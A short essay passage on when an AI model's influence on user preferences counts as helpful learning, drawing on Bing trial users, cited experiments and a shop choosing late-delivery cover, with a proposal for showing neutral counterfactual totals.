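A developer who treated every change in preference as damage would remove much of what makes an assistant useful. People who use a tutor or a therapist usually hope to end up wanting somewhat different things. Many of the Google users who were paid to try Bing stayed with it because it was better than they had expected, and the people in Shi and colleagues' experiments seem to have learned that strangers could be kind. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the influence can look desirable if the same numbers are given a different story. If Bob dreads his first piano lessons and later loves them, the assistant that talked him into them has probably helped him.

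One way to recognise learning is to have the shops that began with A try B for a while, and the shops that began with B try A. If their choices differed because each group knew only one kind of cover, the difference should shrink once both know the same facts. If it persists, what each shop wants still depends on the assistant's first guess. The change is not necessarily bad, since people can be glad of a taste they acquired by accident. But the assistant can no longer use the shops' agreement to justify its guess.

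Shops would take years to learn about late-delivery cover this way, because parcels are rarely late enough to cause a large loss. An assistant that keeps records could speed this up. At the end of each year, it could calculate what the shop would have paid and recovered under each kind of cover for the parcels the shop sent. It could then show both totals, explain that one year may be unusual, and ask which cover the shop wants from now on, with neither option preselected.
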